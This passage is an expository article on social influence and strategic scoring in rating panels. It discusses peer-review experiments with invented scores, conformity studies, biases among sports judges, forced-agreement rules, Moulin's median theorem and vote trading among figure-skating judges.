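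These results concern influence, not accuracy. The simulations drew the members' starting values at random, so a highly reliable member's value was no closer to the truth than anyone else's. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad also report that they searched the literature intensively and found no established empirical evidence for the effect, only anecdotes and some suggestive work on company boards. The model shows how a first-speaker advantage could arise among well-meaning people, but whether it does depends largely on how far real raters move when they see a colleague's score.

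### An experiment with invented scores

Teplitskiy and colleagues measured this directly in a real competition for medical research proposals. Boudreau's review of randomised experiments in live peer review, revised in January 2026, notes that causal research on scientific evaluation is still limited, so the study is unusual.

The researchers recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 short proposals for using computation to solve health problems. Each reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8, where 8 was best. Most then saw a range of scores, such as 2 to 5, which supposedly came from other reviewers of the same proposal. The researchers had invented these scores and always placed the whole range above or below the reviewer's own score. They chose the direction at random for scores from 3 to 6, but always showed a higher range to reviewers who had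 given a 1 or 2 and a lower range to those who had given a 7 or 8. A control group saw only their own scores again. Everyone could then revise their scores.

Reviewers changed their scores in 47.1% of the reviews in which they saw invented scores, and in none of the 30 control reviews. The control group was small, but if the invitation to revise had by itself led to changes in 10% of reviews, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing no changes in 30. All but one of the changes were toward the scores the reviewers had seen, and nearly nine in ten were by a single point.

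Reviewers were anonymous to one another and worked online, so they had little reason to fear disagreeing. This makes learning a more plausible explanation than pressure to agree, although reviewers could also have anchored on the scores they saw. The awards depended only on the original scores, but the reviewers did not know this.

#### Which scores moved most

In *Social Influence among Experts*, reviewers lowered very high scores in 64% of cases but raised very low ones in 24%. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined this experiment with a second one, in which five proposals would receive up to $50,000 each. Together, the experiments included 369 reviewers and 761 reviews. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by an average of 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by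 0.45.

Lane and colleagues interpret this as a general bias toward negative information. The evidence is weaker for scores in the middle of the scale, where reviewers could see either higher or lower scores. In the basic comparison, these scores fell by 0.63 points when reviewers saw lower scores and rose by 0.56 when they saw higher ones. The gap is larger in some versions of the analysis, including one that compares the same reviewer's responses to different proposals. But in the first experiment alone, reviewers with middling scores were about equally likely to revise in either direction. Part of the overall difference may therefore come from reviewers' reluctance to abandon a very low score, perhaps because they gave it after finding what they thought was a fatal flaw.

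Reviewers in the second experiment also explained their decisions. About 85% of the comments written after seeing lower scores discussed the proposal itself, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after similar ones. One reviewer who had given a 5 lowered it to 3 after seeing a range of 1 to 3, explaining that the applicants had not said how they would control for a major confounding factor. The invented scores could not have contained any information about that flaw, even though the change looks like learning. Seeing them seems to have prompted the reviewer to look again for problems, much as the selective-recall account of anchoring would predict. The flaw may well have been real, but a reviewer who looks only for flaws will find more of them in any proposal, however good.

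Lane and colleagues estimated the effect of sharing real scores from 160 reviews in which the invented range happened to include the average of the other reviewers' actual scores. Reviewers lowered their scores in 25% of these and raised them in about 9%. When the researchers re-ranked the proposals using the revised scores, only six of the top ten in the first experiment and three of the top five in the second kept their places. With so few reviews per proposal, these rankings would be unstable anyway, and the researchers had no independent measure of quality to show whether the new winners were better.

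#### Who moved most

In *Social Influence among Experts*, women changed their scores about 14 percentage points more often than men. The difference was 12.5 points after controlling for academic rank, confidence, expertise and other characteristics, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 24 points. The difference was largest for proposals with few female reviewers, which the researchers used as a sign of a male-dominated field, and it disappeared when roughly half or more of the reviewers were women.

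Teplitskiy and colleagues measured status by the h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Reviewers in the top 10% were about 27 percentage points less likely to change their scores than those in the bottom half.

These differences might have been sensible if women had been less accurate reviewers or high-status reviewers more accurate. The researchers had no record of the proposals' true merit, so they checked how far each reviewer's original score was from the average of the others. Men and women were about equally far from it, and status made almost no difference. Men and women also reported similar confidence in their scores. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that some reviewers relied on stereotypes when comparing themselves with colleagues they could not see, and that women in male-dominated fields therefore assumed the others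 were more competent. This explanation fits the pattern, but the experiment did not measure what reviewers thought of the others. Gender and status were also not randomly assigned, so another difference between the groups could be responsible.

The later paper by Lane and colleagues doesn't show whether gender is related to how often raters revise their scores. It uses gender only to predict the average change in score, where increases and decreases cancel out. A group that revised more often in both directions would show no difference on that measure.

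Raters who are less willing to revise their scores have more influence on the panel's result, even when everyone reveals their scores at the same time. Suppose A, B and C reveal scores of 4, 5 and 7 and may then revise them. B and C both change their scores to the average of 5.33, while A, a famous professor, stays at 4. The mean falls from 5.33 to 4.89, and A's original score now has five ninths of the weight instead of a third. A panel whose members have different perspectives can therefore still produce a result that mostly reflects the view of whoever is least inclined to reconsider.

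The reviewers were much less sensitive to where the scores supposedly came from. Some saw scores attributed to life scientists and others to data scientists. They revised 48.1% of the time when the source was from their own discipline and 46.1% when it was not. Teplitskiy and colleagues had reasoned that scores from another discipline should be more useful, because colleagues with the same training tend to make the same errors. But by their own formula, equally reliable raters should move the same distance whether or not their errors are correlated, so the reviewers weren't clearly wrong to treat the two sources alike. Some may also have overlooked the label.

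### Giving others too little weight

The invented scores influenced many reviewers, but reviewers probably gave them too little weight. On average, the middle of the range they saw was 2.75 points from their own score, and they moved by about half a point, or roughly a fifth of the gap, counting those who didn't move. A reviewer who considered one other person equally reliable should have moved halfway, and further here because the range appeared to come from more than one person. Rounding can't explain such a small change, since half the gap is more than a full point on the scale.

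An individual reviewer might have good reason to trust their own judgement more than other people's, but the reviewers could not all have been right to do so, because they were one another's colleagues and could not all be better than average. The tendency to give one's own judgement too much weight is known as *egocentric discounting*. *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, an earlier draft of the study by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, describes it as one of the most consistent findings in research on how people use information. It appears even in experiments where participants would earn more money by giving others' views more weight. One likely reason is that C knows all the considerations behind their own 7 but sees only the number when shown A's 4.

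This mistake is partly useful for a panel that averages its scores. Suppose A and C are equally reliable, with independent errors of variance 1, and C moves part of the way toward A's score.

| Share of the gap C moves | Error variance of C's stated score | Error variance of the mean of A's and C's stated scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One fifth | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| One half | 0.50 | 0.625 |

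Moving halfway is the best of the three choices for C but the worst for the panel, because the mean then gives A three quarters of the weight. Moving a fifth of the way gives C nearly two thirds of the possible improvement and makes the panel's mean only slightly worse. If the panel will average the scores anyway, the mean is best when C reports the private 7.

The calculation applies when C sees only A's score. If A also points out that the proposed trial has no control group, and C had overlooked this, C's 7 was based on a misreading. Correcting the misreading removes an error from C's score without adding any of A's errors, and it makes the panel's mean more accurate.

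## Pressure to agree with the panel

C may lower a 7 to a 6 after hearing A's 4 and B's 5 either because C has learned from their scores or because C doesn't want to stand out. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gave these motives the names psychologists still use. *Informational influence* leads people to accept what others say as evidence about the facts, while *normative influence* leads them to conform to what others expect.

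Learning from colleagues and feeling pressure to agree with them usually occur together, but they affect a panel differently. A rater who is learning has reason to move further toward more reliable colleagues. A rater under pressure moves further when disagreeing has worse consequences, which might include an awkward silence, a colleague's resentment or the loss of a place on the panel. These consequences need not depend on who is right. If C gives a 6 without believing it, the panel also loses the only sign that anyone thought the item deserved a 7.

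### Telling the two motives apart

C's stated score is 6 whether C was persuaded or gave in, so a researcher can't tell the motive from that score alone. The researcher can ask C to score the item again in private. If C says 6 again, C was probably persuaded, and if C goes back to 7, the 6 was probably a concession. The researcher can also make the scores anonymous, so that C has the same information but much less reason to fear disagreeing. A third test is to stop showing C the other raters' scores and see whether C's scores for later items return to their old level. All three tests rely on the assumption that pressure works only while other people can see the score. They also can't separate learning from anchoring, because the effects of both could persist in private.

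Deutsch and Gerard tested the effect of anonymity on 101 college students, who had to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The task was so easy that people who did an earlier version of it alone made well under one error on average. But in 24 of the 36 rounds, all the other participants appeared to give the same wrong answer. Some students sat face to face with these participants, who were accomplices of the experimenters and answered aloud. Other students sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and saw lights on a panel that they believed showed other people's answers. The experimenters also told some of the students behind partitions that their group was one of twenty, and that the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets.

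| Condition | Average number of errors that matched the others' wrong answers, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Behind partitions | 5.92 |
| Behind partitions, with a group prize | 12.47 |

The partitions reduced errors by only about a sixth, which suggests that students mostly treated the others' answers as evidence. But many students had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so the comparison probably understates the role of pressure.

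The prize more than doubled the errors, even though it rewarded accuracy. Seven of the 15 students who could win it said, without being asked, that they felt an obligation to the others, and nobody in the same condition without a prize did. Deutsch and Gerard attribute the increase to normative influence. Some of the increase may have been informational, because people with a prize to win have more reason to answer carefully and so seem more trustworthy. Either way, a scoring panel is more like the groups with a prize than like strangers behind partitions, because its members share responsibility for one result.

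Writing an answer down first made students much harder to influence. Those behind partitions without a prize averaged 1.37 errors if they first wrote their answer on a sheet of paper and 5.92 if they did not. The experimenters did not collect the sheets, but Deutsch and Gerard suspect that students felt somebody might read them. When students wrote on an erasable pad that nobody else would see, they averaged 3.90 errors. People apparently feel some pressure to stand by an earlier answer, and more if they think others know it. This would help C resist the panel's expectations, but it could also make C slower to correct a real mistake.

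Amini, Ekström and colleagues (2015), in *Does Gender Diversity Promote Non-Conformity?*, had business students solve visual puzzles alone, then aloud in groups of six, then alone again. In 12 of the 30 public rounds, the last student to answer unknowingly had a different puzzle from the rest, and usually heard five people agree on an answer that was wrong for that puzzle. These students went along with the others in 37% of 142 usable cases in Stockholm, and in 36% of 280 cases in a repeat of the experiment at a Norwegian business school. In Stockholm, they kept the group's answer in the final private round in only about 10% of all cases, so most of those who had gone along later abandoned that answer.

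Amini and colleagues point out that some students may have forgotten the group's answer by the time they saw the puzzle again. A student who had been persuaded and then forgot would look like one who had only given in, so the evidence of pressure may not be as strong as it looks. In both experiments, students who did worse on the first set of puzzles were more prone to both kinds of influence. In Stockholm, groups that mixed men and women showed less normative influence than single-sex groups, but this difference did not appear in the larger Norwegian experiment.

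### Judges who see their colleagues' scores

Judging panels in some sports use open feedback, in which each judge scores a performance and then sees the other judges' scores before the next one. The feedback comes after the score is given, so any conformity can appear only in the scores for later performances.

*Difficulty Bias in Figure Skating*, by Cheng and Gonzalez, cites an experiment with 23 certified Flemish judges of women's gymnastics as evidence of a conformity bias. The researchers randomly divided the judges into panels of up to five and had every panel rate the same 30 videotaped vaults, 15 in each of two phases. Judges on some panels could see one another's scores in both phases, some only in the first, some only in the second, and some in neither.

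The second phase is meant to show why raters move toward the panel. Suppose C sees that A and B gave the first vault a 4 and a 5 while C gave it a 7, and so scores the next few vaults lower. Then the feedback stops. If C had decided that 7 was too generous, C should go on scoring low. If C only wanted to avoid standing out, C should drift back to the old standard, because the raters can no longer see one another's scores. The important comparison is therefore between panels that had feedback only in the first phase and panels that never had it, since neither could see any scores during the second phase.

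In the first phase, scores varied less within panels that received feedback. This conformity continued in the second phase, after the feedback stopped. The researchers concluded that judges had conformed because they were unsure of the correct scores and learned from one another, not because they feared standing out.

Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues (2006) had found the opposite with the same design in *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping*. Their 27 certified judges rated the difficulty of 30 videotaped performances. Feedback again brought the scores within a panel closer together in the first phase, but the effect did not last once the feedback stopped. They concluded that these judges had probably been responding to pressure, but noted that the conformity had lasted in earlier research on synchronised swimming.

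The experiments were too small to establish that gymnastics judges learn while rope-skipping judges give in. With 23 or 27 judges in panels of up to five, most of the four combinations of feedback would have had only one or two panels, unless the panels were much smaller than the limit. Members of a panel influence one another, so five judges on the same panel don't count as five independent observations, and a few unusual judges could have produced the difference between the sports.

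The judges' scores in the second phase also leave their motive uncertain. The gymnastics judges might have stuck to their panel's standard out of caution, expecting someone to compare their scores later. The rope-skipping judges might have learned something from their colleagues and then gradually forgotten it. The two experiments do establish fairly well that feedback makes experienced judges agree more, even when it arrives after they have scored.

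Judo judges face more direct pressure. A referee announces a score, and two judges of lower status must publicly correct it if they disagree. Researchers asked 20 certified Flemish judges to score two sets of 11 ambiguous video sequences, one set with the referee's score and one without. In both sets, judges who knew the referee's score deviated from it at least 10% less often than judges who did not.

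This experiment can't separate the motives, because the referee's score is both evidence from a senior colleague and uncomfortable to contradict. The score could also have acted as an anchor. The ambiguity of the sequences probably increased the effect. Deutsch and Gerard's students followed the others slightly more often when they judged the lines from memory, averaging 2.60 errors compared with 2.20 when they could see the lines.

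### When raters are anonymous

Investment professionals on one online platform have less to fear from disagreeing, because the other users don't know who they are. They post investment recommendations and rate one another's from 1 to 5 stars on the quality of the analysis and on how well they expect the stock to perform. According to *We Follow The Herd When Ratings Are Used*, a summary of research on the platform, the site hides the first four ratings of each recommendation and then displays the average. Botelho (2024), in *From Audience to Evaluator*, compared ratings by people who could see earlier ratings with those by people who could not.

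Later ratings were 54–63% closer to earlier ones when the earlier ones were visible. Part of this could be arithmetic. An average of several ratings varies less than a single rating, so a new rating will tend to be closer to it even if the rater can't see it. But if ratings were independent and equally variable, this would reduce the typical gap between a new rating and the average of the earlier ones by at most about 29%, from √2 to 1 times the spread of individual ratings. The shift was also immediate rather than gradual, and coincided with the average appearing.

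Because the raters were anonymous, they were probably not protecting their reputations. They may instead have copied their rivals for fear of falling behind, or assumed that their peers knew better. Botelho found that deference to peers was a dominant reason. Only professionals with specialised expertise resisted it, and their ratings were more likely to diverge from earlier ones. In the *Online Appendix for From Audience to Evaluator*, Botelho counts raters as having expertise if they had previously submitted a recommendation for a stock in the same industry.

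The specialists' behaviour supports the informational explanation, because they had less to learn from other people. It also suggests that anonymous scoring would not stop C from following the panel if C thought the others knew more. The initial ratings may not have deserved so much trust, since Botelho found no evidence that they were related to a recommendation's long-term performance.

Some of the convergence may have come from people choosing not to rate. About 10% of people who viewed a recommendation rated it when no score was visible, compared with 4% when one was. If people who disagreed with the average were more likely to skip rating, the remaining ratings would be closer to it even if nobody had changed their mind. A panel that allows abstentions could lose dissenting scores in the same way.

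Identifiable raters have reputations to protect, but this doesn't always make them agree. Minjae Kim and Daniel DellaPosta studied product reviewers who wanted credibility with their audience and with other reviewers. According to Rice Business's summary, the reviewers balanced agreeing with the crowd against deviating from it because they wanted to seem both legitimate and skilful. A panellist might likewise exaggerate a disagreement to show independence.

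### Rules that penalise disagreement

An organisation can create pressure to agree even among raters who never see each other's scores. *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement* (Linacre, 2002) describes a common rule for assessments in which two judges rate each piece of work, supposedly independently. If their ratings differ by more than one point, a third judge rates the work, and the new rating replaces whichever of the first two is further from it. Judges who too often differ from their partners have to retrain and may lose their position.

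Suppose A and C are the original pair and give an item a 4 and a 7. B then gives it a 5, which replaces C's 7 because C's score is further from B's than A's is. The final score is the mean of 4 and 5, which is 4.5. If the item deserves a 6, as in the earlier example, this is 1.5 points too low, whereas the mean of all three scores would be only 0.67 too low. C gets a mark against their record despite being as accurate as B and more accurate than A.

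Next time, C may try to guess what the other judge will say. Suppose C thinks an item deserves a 7 and expects the other judge to give it a 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities of 20%, 35%, 25%, 15% and 5%. If C gives a 7, there is a 45% chance of being within one point of the other judge. If C gives a 5, the chance is 80%. C can respond to this pressure without having seen any scores. Agreement thresholds for people who label AI training data could create the same incentive.

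To show what the rule does to the data, Linacre made up ratings for seven pieces of work on a scale from 1 to 6, with no two judges differing by more than one point on any piece. He then ran a Rasch analysis, which uses the pattern of ratings to estimate how good each piece is and how severe each judge is. Both estimates are in logits, which are units of log-odds. Each extra logit of quality multiplies the odds of getting a given mark, rather than the mark just below it, by about 2.7.

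In Linacre's made-up data, the scale covered about 40 logits. If the five steps between the six marks were equal, each would cover about 8 logits, enough to multiply those odds by about 3,000. Judges would have to tell each grade from the next with almost no mistakes, which is hard to believe of people marking essays. Yet analysts sometimes report scales of more than 30 logits for real assessments that use this kind of rule.

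The estimate is so large because the analysis assumes that judges rate independently, and independent judges could agree this closely only if they were extraordinarily precise. But the rule produced the agreement. Linacre points out that two perfectly reliable judges who always gave identical ratings would act as one judge. Similarly, the formula for the effective number of raters gives a value of one, however many raters there are, if their errors have a correlation of 1.

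Linacre's example shows what complete compliance would look like, but it doesn't measure how many real judges comply. Large disagreements are also worth investigating, since some come from slips or from a rater misreading the work. Linacre would investigate such ratings without automatically rejecting them. *Figure Skating Fairness* recommends a similar approach, using a Rasch analysis to adjust for each judge's severity and flag unusual ratings. But if judges expect a flag to count against them, flagging outlying ratings could create much the same pressure as replacing those ratings.

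### Outlier aversion in figure skating

Figure-skating judges have had a reason to avoid unusual scores, because officials later assessed them by how well their scores matched those of the other judges. In *Outlier Aversion in Subjective Evaluation*, Lee (2008) tested whether they did so, using scores from the World Figure Skating Championships between 2001 and 2003. Lee followed individual judges from one score to the next and found that they adjusted their scores to reach a target level of agreement with the others.

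In 2003, a new judging system provided a second test by making judges anonymous and selecting them at random. In *Extreme Sports Evaluation*, an earlier version of the research, Lee (2004) found that the spread of the scores depended on how officials assessed the judges. Lee estimated that agreement removed at least 14% of the information in the scores. That is equivalent to losing more than one of nine independent judges.

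Shared information could also make skating judges agree. Courty finds in *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?* that judges rely on skaters' scores from the first stage of a competition when marking the second, despite explicit instructions not to. That could explain some of the agreement within a competition, but it doesn't readily explain why the spread of scores should depend on how officials assess judges. Lee's comparison isn't conclusive either, because the reform changed several things at once.

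Anonymity can protect judges who disagree, but it also makes misconduct harder to detect. Zitzewitz's *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* examines reforms that hid which skating judge gave which mark. After the reforms, the advantage skaters gained from having a judge from their own country increased slightly. That advantage can reflect vote trading as well as national bias.

Trimming limits the influence of outliers without punishing the people who give them. The panel drops the highest and lowest scores before averaging, so in the running example only B's 5 would count. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) compared panels with and without trimming, using 29,383 scores by experts from different countries. Experts gave significantly higher scores to competitors from their own country when the panel did not trim, but generally not when it did. Experts have less to gain from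 inflating a score under trimming, because an inflated score is likely to be the highest and have little effect on the mean. Trimming discards honest outliers too, but a judge who gives one doesn't risk retraining or dismissal.

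## Scoring as bargaining

Anchoring, learning and pressure to agree all pull later scores toward earlier ones. But a rater who cares mainly about the panel's result can have a reason to move further from the earlier scores. Suppose C thinks an application deserves a 7, has just heard A's 4 and B's 5, and knows that the panel will take the mean. If C says 7, the mean is 5.33, and a higher score would bring it closer to 7. A *strategic score* is one that a rater chooses to move the panel's result rather than to report their own judgement.

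### Exaggerating under the mean

The simplest model assumes that each rater wants the panel's result to equal their private score. If n raters score an item and the panel takes the mean, a rater gets exactly the result they want by stating

n × (private score) − (sum of the other raters' stated scores).

If this number is off the scale, the best choice is the nearest end of the scale.

If A and B honestly score 4 and 5, the formula gives 3 × 7 − 9 = 12 for C, so C states 10 and the mean is 6.33. If A goes last instead, after honest scores of 7 and 5, the formula gives 3 × 4 − 12 = 0, so A states 1 and the mean is 4.33. The private scores are the same in both cases, but the means differ by two points. This order effect favours the last rater, whereas anchoring and learning favour the first.

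Suppose all three raters are strategic and can keep revising their scores. C goes up to 10 and A goes down to 1. B wants a mean of 5, so B gives 3 × 5 − 11 = 4. These scores are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater can do better by changing only their own score. Going last no longer helps C, whose earlier advantage came from A and B being honest. If the raters score in sequence, know what the others want and think ahead, the mean is 5 in all six orders.

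When the final result is the mean of all scores and every rater wants a different result, every equilibrium has the same form. Raters who want a higher result than the final one give the maximum score, and those who want a lower one give the minimum. At most one rater gives a score in between, and that rater gets exactly the result they want. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) credits the proof to Renault and Trannoy (2005).

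The result therefore depends on where the scale ends. Suppose three raters privately score an item 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 10, so the honest mean is 3. Strategic raters would state 1, 1 and 10. The mean would then be 4, the most generous rater's private score, because the scale leaves far more room to exaggerate upward than downward. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same raters would state 1, 3 and 5, and the mean would be 3.

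In the model, raters don't learn from one another's scores, so C still wants a 7 after hearing a 4 and a 5. Raters who only wanted an accurate result and thought one another equally reliable would state their private scores. But even without a selfish motive, C may exaggerate because they trust their own judgement more than the panel's, as research on egocentric discounting suggests many people do.

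### The median and Moulin's theorem

The median of the honest scores is also 5, and C can't raise it by exaggerating, because the median of 4, 5 and 10 is still 5. C could change it only by giving a score below 5, which would lower it. Similarly, A can't lower the median and could only raise it, by giving a score above 5. B already has the result they want.

A rater whose private score is above the median can change the median only by stating a score below it, which moves the result further from what they want. Honesty is therefore never worse than any other choice, whatever scores the others state. A rule with this property is called *strategy-proof*.

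Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed how few rules are strategy-proof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting their favourite result. He assumed that the possible results lie in order along a line, that each rater reports only their favourite, and that preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each rater likes results less the further they lie from that favourite in either direction. A rule is anonymous if its result doesn't depend on which rater gave which score, and efficient if no other result would please one rater more without pleasing another less. Moulin proved that every strategy-proof, anonymous and efficient rule adds some fixed ballots to the raters' own and takes the median of the whole set.

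The usual statement of the theorem, as in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), has one fewer fixed ballot than there are raters and calls them phantom voters. With three raters there are two, and their positions determine the rule:

| Fixed ballots | All ballots, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 10 | 5, the ordinary median |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 4, 5, 7 | 4, the lowest score |
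| 10 and 10 | 4, 5, 7, 10, 10 | 7, the highest score |
| 4 and 7 | 4, 4, 5, 7, 7 | 5 |

In the last row, the fixed ballots are evenly spaced along the scale, which makes the rule approximate the mean. The rule would give a 4 for private scores of 2, 3 and 4. In both examples, honest raters under this rule get the same result as strategic raters under the mean.

The mean is anonymous and efficient but is not a median of this kind, so the theorem implies that some raters will sometimes gain by misreporting. The same is true of a mean that drops only the highest and lowest of five scores.

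The theorem treats raters as honest, in Moulin's sense, when they report the result they want, even if they think the item deserves a different score. A judge who wants a compatriot to win may want a 10 however badly the compatriot performs. Reporting that 10 is then honest, and using the median only limits how much it distorts the result.

Preferences may also have more than one peak. If a project is useless without full funding, C might most want a 9 but prefer a 2 to a 5, so that the money goes elsewhere. Even when honest scoring is each rater's best strategy, raters can get stuck on a bad result. If A, B and C all state 9, none of them can change the median alone, though all three would prefer a 7.

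The theorem also covers only one score at a time. When several items share a fixed budget, the median amounts may not add up to the total, and adjusting them to fit can reward misreporting again. Puppe and Rollmann give an example in which five voters divide 100 units among three projects. If all five are honest, the medians are 10, 10 and 60, which the panel scales up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. One voter wants 20, 20 and 60, and can get it by reporting 35, 35 and 30. This lowers the third median to 30, and the panel then scales 10, 10 and 30 up to 20, 20 and 60.

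### What people do under each rule

Puppe and Rollmann tested the two rules in a laboratory, with groups of five dividing a budget among three projects. Each participant had an assigned ideal division and did worse the further the group's result was from it. Under the mean, participants voted for extremes much as the theory predicts, at least when the best strategy was easy to see. They voted truthfully more often under the scaled median, but less often than the theory suggests. Many cast untruthful votes that served them just as well as truthful ones, and nobody succeeded at the kind of manipulation described above. The scaled median still produced better results for the participants overall.

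A panel that uses the median should therefore expect some pointless exaggeration. If C states 10, the result is still 5, but anyone who later reads the individual scores will think one rater found the application outstanding.

Trimming is a compromise between the two rules. In *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023) found both mathematically and in experiments that people keep exaggerating unless the trimming is very heavy. They do so because an exaggerated score still affects the result after the panel drops it. Suppose four raters give an item 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a fifth thinks it deserves a 5 but wants it to do well. With the highest and lowest scores trimmed, an honest 5 gives a result of 5.33. A 10 gives 6, because the panel drops the 10 and keeps the 7 that it would otherwise have dropped. A 7 would also give 6, so trimming does remove the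 reward for going above 7.

### Telling exaggeration from anchoring

Exaggeration pushes scores apart, unlike anchoring, which pulls them together. When the final score is the mean, a one-point increase in A's score lowers C's best strategic score by one point, unless C is already at the end of the scale. If C is anchoring, learning or giving in to pressure, C's score normally goes up too.

Ordinary panel records don't clearly show whether reviewers exaggerate their scores strategically, because a good application raises both reviewers' scores. Teplitskiy and colleagues ran an experiment that showed reviewers invented scores, and all but one of the changes reviewers made were toward the scores they saw. This is strong evidence against strategic exaggeration in that competition, though the reviewers had little personal stake in who won.

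The two effects can also cancel out. If anchoring lowers C's score by a point and C adds a point to compensate for A, C still gives a 7 and appears to have ignored A. One way to separate the effects is to change only the aggregation rule. Anchoring shouldn't depend on whether the panel will use the mean or the median, but exaggeration should be less common under the median. Another way is to compare items in which a rater has a stake with items in which they have none.

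Krumer and colleagues studied trimming by using a change of this kind in freeski halfpipe. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the mean of five judges' scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The sport then switched to trimming, with panels of six or occasionally seven. Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the rest of the panel gave the same run. Afterwards the difference was 0.125 points, which could be due to chance. Before the change, judges also gave compatriots the panel's highest score in about 28% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance. On the later six-judge panels, they did so in 19% of cases for men and 21% for women, compared with 17% expected by chance.

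One would expect this if judges had been inflating scores to move the mean. But the drop of 0.24 points is not statistically significant, so the evidence that trimming changed their behaviour is weaker than it looks from the before-and-after figures. Krumer and colleagues found that the bias fell by 66%, and they calculate that adding a sixth judge could explain a fall of at most 20%.

Pressure to agree is harder to rule out. The official results now mark the dropped scores, so everyone can see whose score was extreme. About a year after the switch, the head judge also began receiving an automatic alert when scores were unusually far apart. Judges may have become less generous to compatriots either because inflating a score worked less well or because it was more embarrassing.

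### When everyone has to agree

Some panels have no formula for combining scores and must talk until everyone accepts the same one. Each rater can then block a result, so the score depends heavily on what happens if the panel fails to agree.

Suppose an item without an agreed score gets a 3 by default, and each rater wants only a result as close as possible to their private score. A wants a 4 and would rather have the default than anything above 5. Since nobody wants less than a 4, the panel will settle somewhere between 4 and 5. If the default is a 9, C, who wants a 7, would rather have the default than anything below 5, and the panel will settle between 5 and 7. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, but the default changes which rater loses least if they fail to agree.

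Within that range, raters have an incentive to open with an extreme score. If A and C open honestly with 4 and 7 and split the difference, they get 5.5. If C opens with 10 instead, the midpoint is 7, the score C wants. C can also give up three points without real loss, and A may feel obliged to concede something in return. A can protect themselves by opening with 1, which brings the midpoint back to 5.5. The scores then converge as both raters make concessions, so the later stages of bargaining can look just like conformity. A researcher would need the opening scores as well as the final ones to detect exaggeration.

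Research on negotiation suggests that extreme openings work partly through anchoring. In *First offers as anchors*, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) ran three experiments and found that whoever made the first offer, buyer or seller, got a better deal. First offers also strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the other negotiator focused on information that went against the offer, such as the first negotiator's alternatives if the deal fell through.

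HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* gives much the same explanation of the effect as the selective-recall account of anchoring. A high price for a house makes people think about its spacious rooms, and a low one makes them think about its old furnace. On a panel, B could resist C's opening score of 10 by listing the application's weaknesses before replying.

Making the first offer can backfire for negotiators who know too little. Columbia Business School's *Surprising secret behind negotiating win* advises them to find out the item's market value and its value to the other side before making an offer. A rater who gives the first score without knowing the others' views takes a similar risk, because they may propose a lower score than the others would have agreed to.

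A panellist's score isn't quite the same as a first offer, since a buyer knows that the seller wants a high price. Raters who assume that C is giving an honest opinion may be less suspicious, and C then needs to exaggerate less. Suppose C goes first on a panel that takes the mean, and A and B follow the halfway rule from the earlier example. An opening score of 10 would give a mean of 8.17, which is higher than the 7 that C wants. An opening score of 8.25 would give exactly 7.

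### Trading support between items

Raters who score several items can also help each other. Say A, B and C privately give a second application 4, 7 and 5, and the panel uses the median. If everyone scored honestly, both applications would get a 5. But C cares most about the first application and B about the second, so they agree to give each application a 7, and both results rise to 7. For B and C, the result is now two points closer to their private score on the application they care more about, and two points further away on the other. A was one point away from both results and is now three points away.

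Using the median does not prevent this, because two of the three raters can set it. When B goes from 5 to 7 on the first application, the median rises by 2 points, while the mean would rise by only 0.67. For a similar reason, Zitzewitz's *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006) argues that discarding too many extreme scores may make it easier for judges to trade votes.

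Figure skating had a system like this until 2002. Judges ranked the skaters, and a skater's median rank determined their place, so five judges out of nine could decide the winner. At that year's Olympics, five judges allegedly agreed in advance to put a Russian pair first, although most observers thought a Canadian pair had skated better. A French judge said that her national federation had pressured her to support the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing, but she later retracted the claim.

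Zitzewitz looked for vote trading by comparing how the same skaters scored with and without a judge from their own country on the panel. In data from 2000 to 2002, skaters did better with a compatriot on the panel, but only 25–30% of the advantage came from that judge's own score. The rest came from higher scores from the other judges. The compatriot's increase was about three times the other judges' average increase, but a panel of nine has eight other judges. Comparing the compatriot's score with the rest of the panel's would miss most of the advantage.

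The other judges may have expected a favour in return, but the compatriot could also have persuaded them that the skater was good. In data from 2003 to 2009, a compatriot on a skater's own panel raised the judged part of the skater's score by 0.390 points, and a compatriot judging a different discipline at the same event raised it by 0.094 points. The second effect is small but hard to explain without some kind of trade, because a judge in ice dancing doesn't score the pairs.

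Zitzewitz also found that judges tended to favour skaters from certain groups of countries. Shared tastes could explain some of this, but they don't easily explain why a judge would score a foreign skater higher when that skater had a compatriot on the panel. The evidence is indirect, and it can't show which scores were right, since a compatriot judge might sometimes correct an unfair bias against a skater.

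Judges may trade votes partly because of who appoints them. National federations chose the skating judges and tended to pick those who had favoured their own country most in the past. In ski jumping, a central body chose the judges and tended to pick the least biased. Zitzewitz's 2006 study found that ski-jumping judges compensated for their colleagues' national bias instead of trading votes. This is also strategic scoring, since a judge who marks a skier down to offset someone else's inflated score isn't reporting their own opinion, but it makes the panel's result fairer.

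### Managers and calibration meetings

In many companies, a calibration committee of managers reviews and adjusts the performance ratings that supervisors give their staff, so a supervisor's rating is something like an opening offer.

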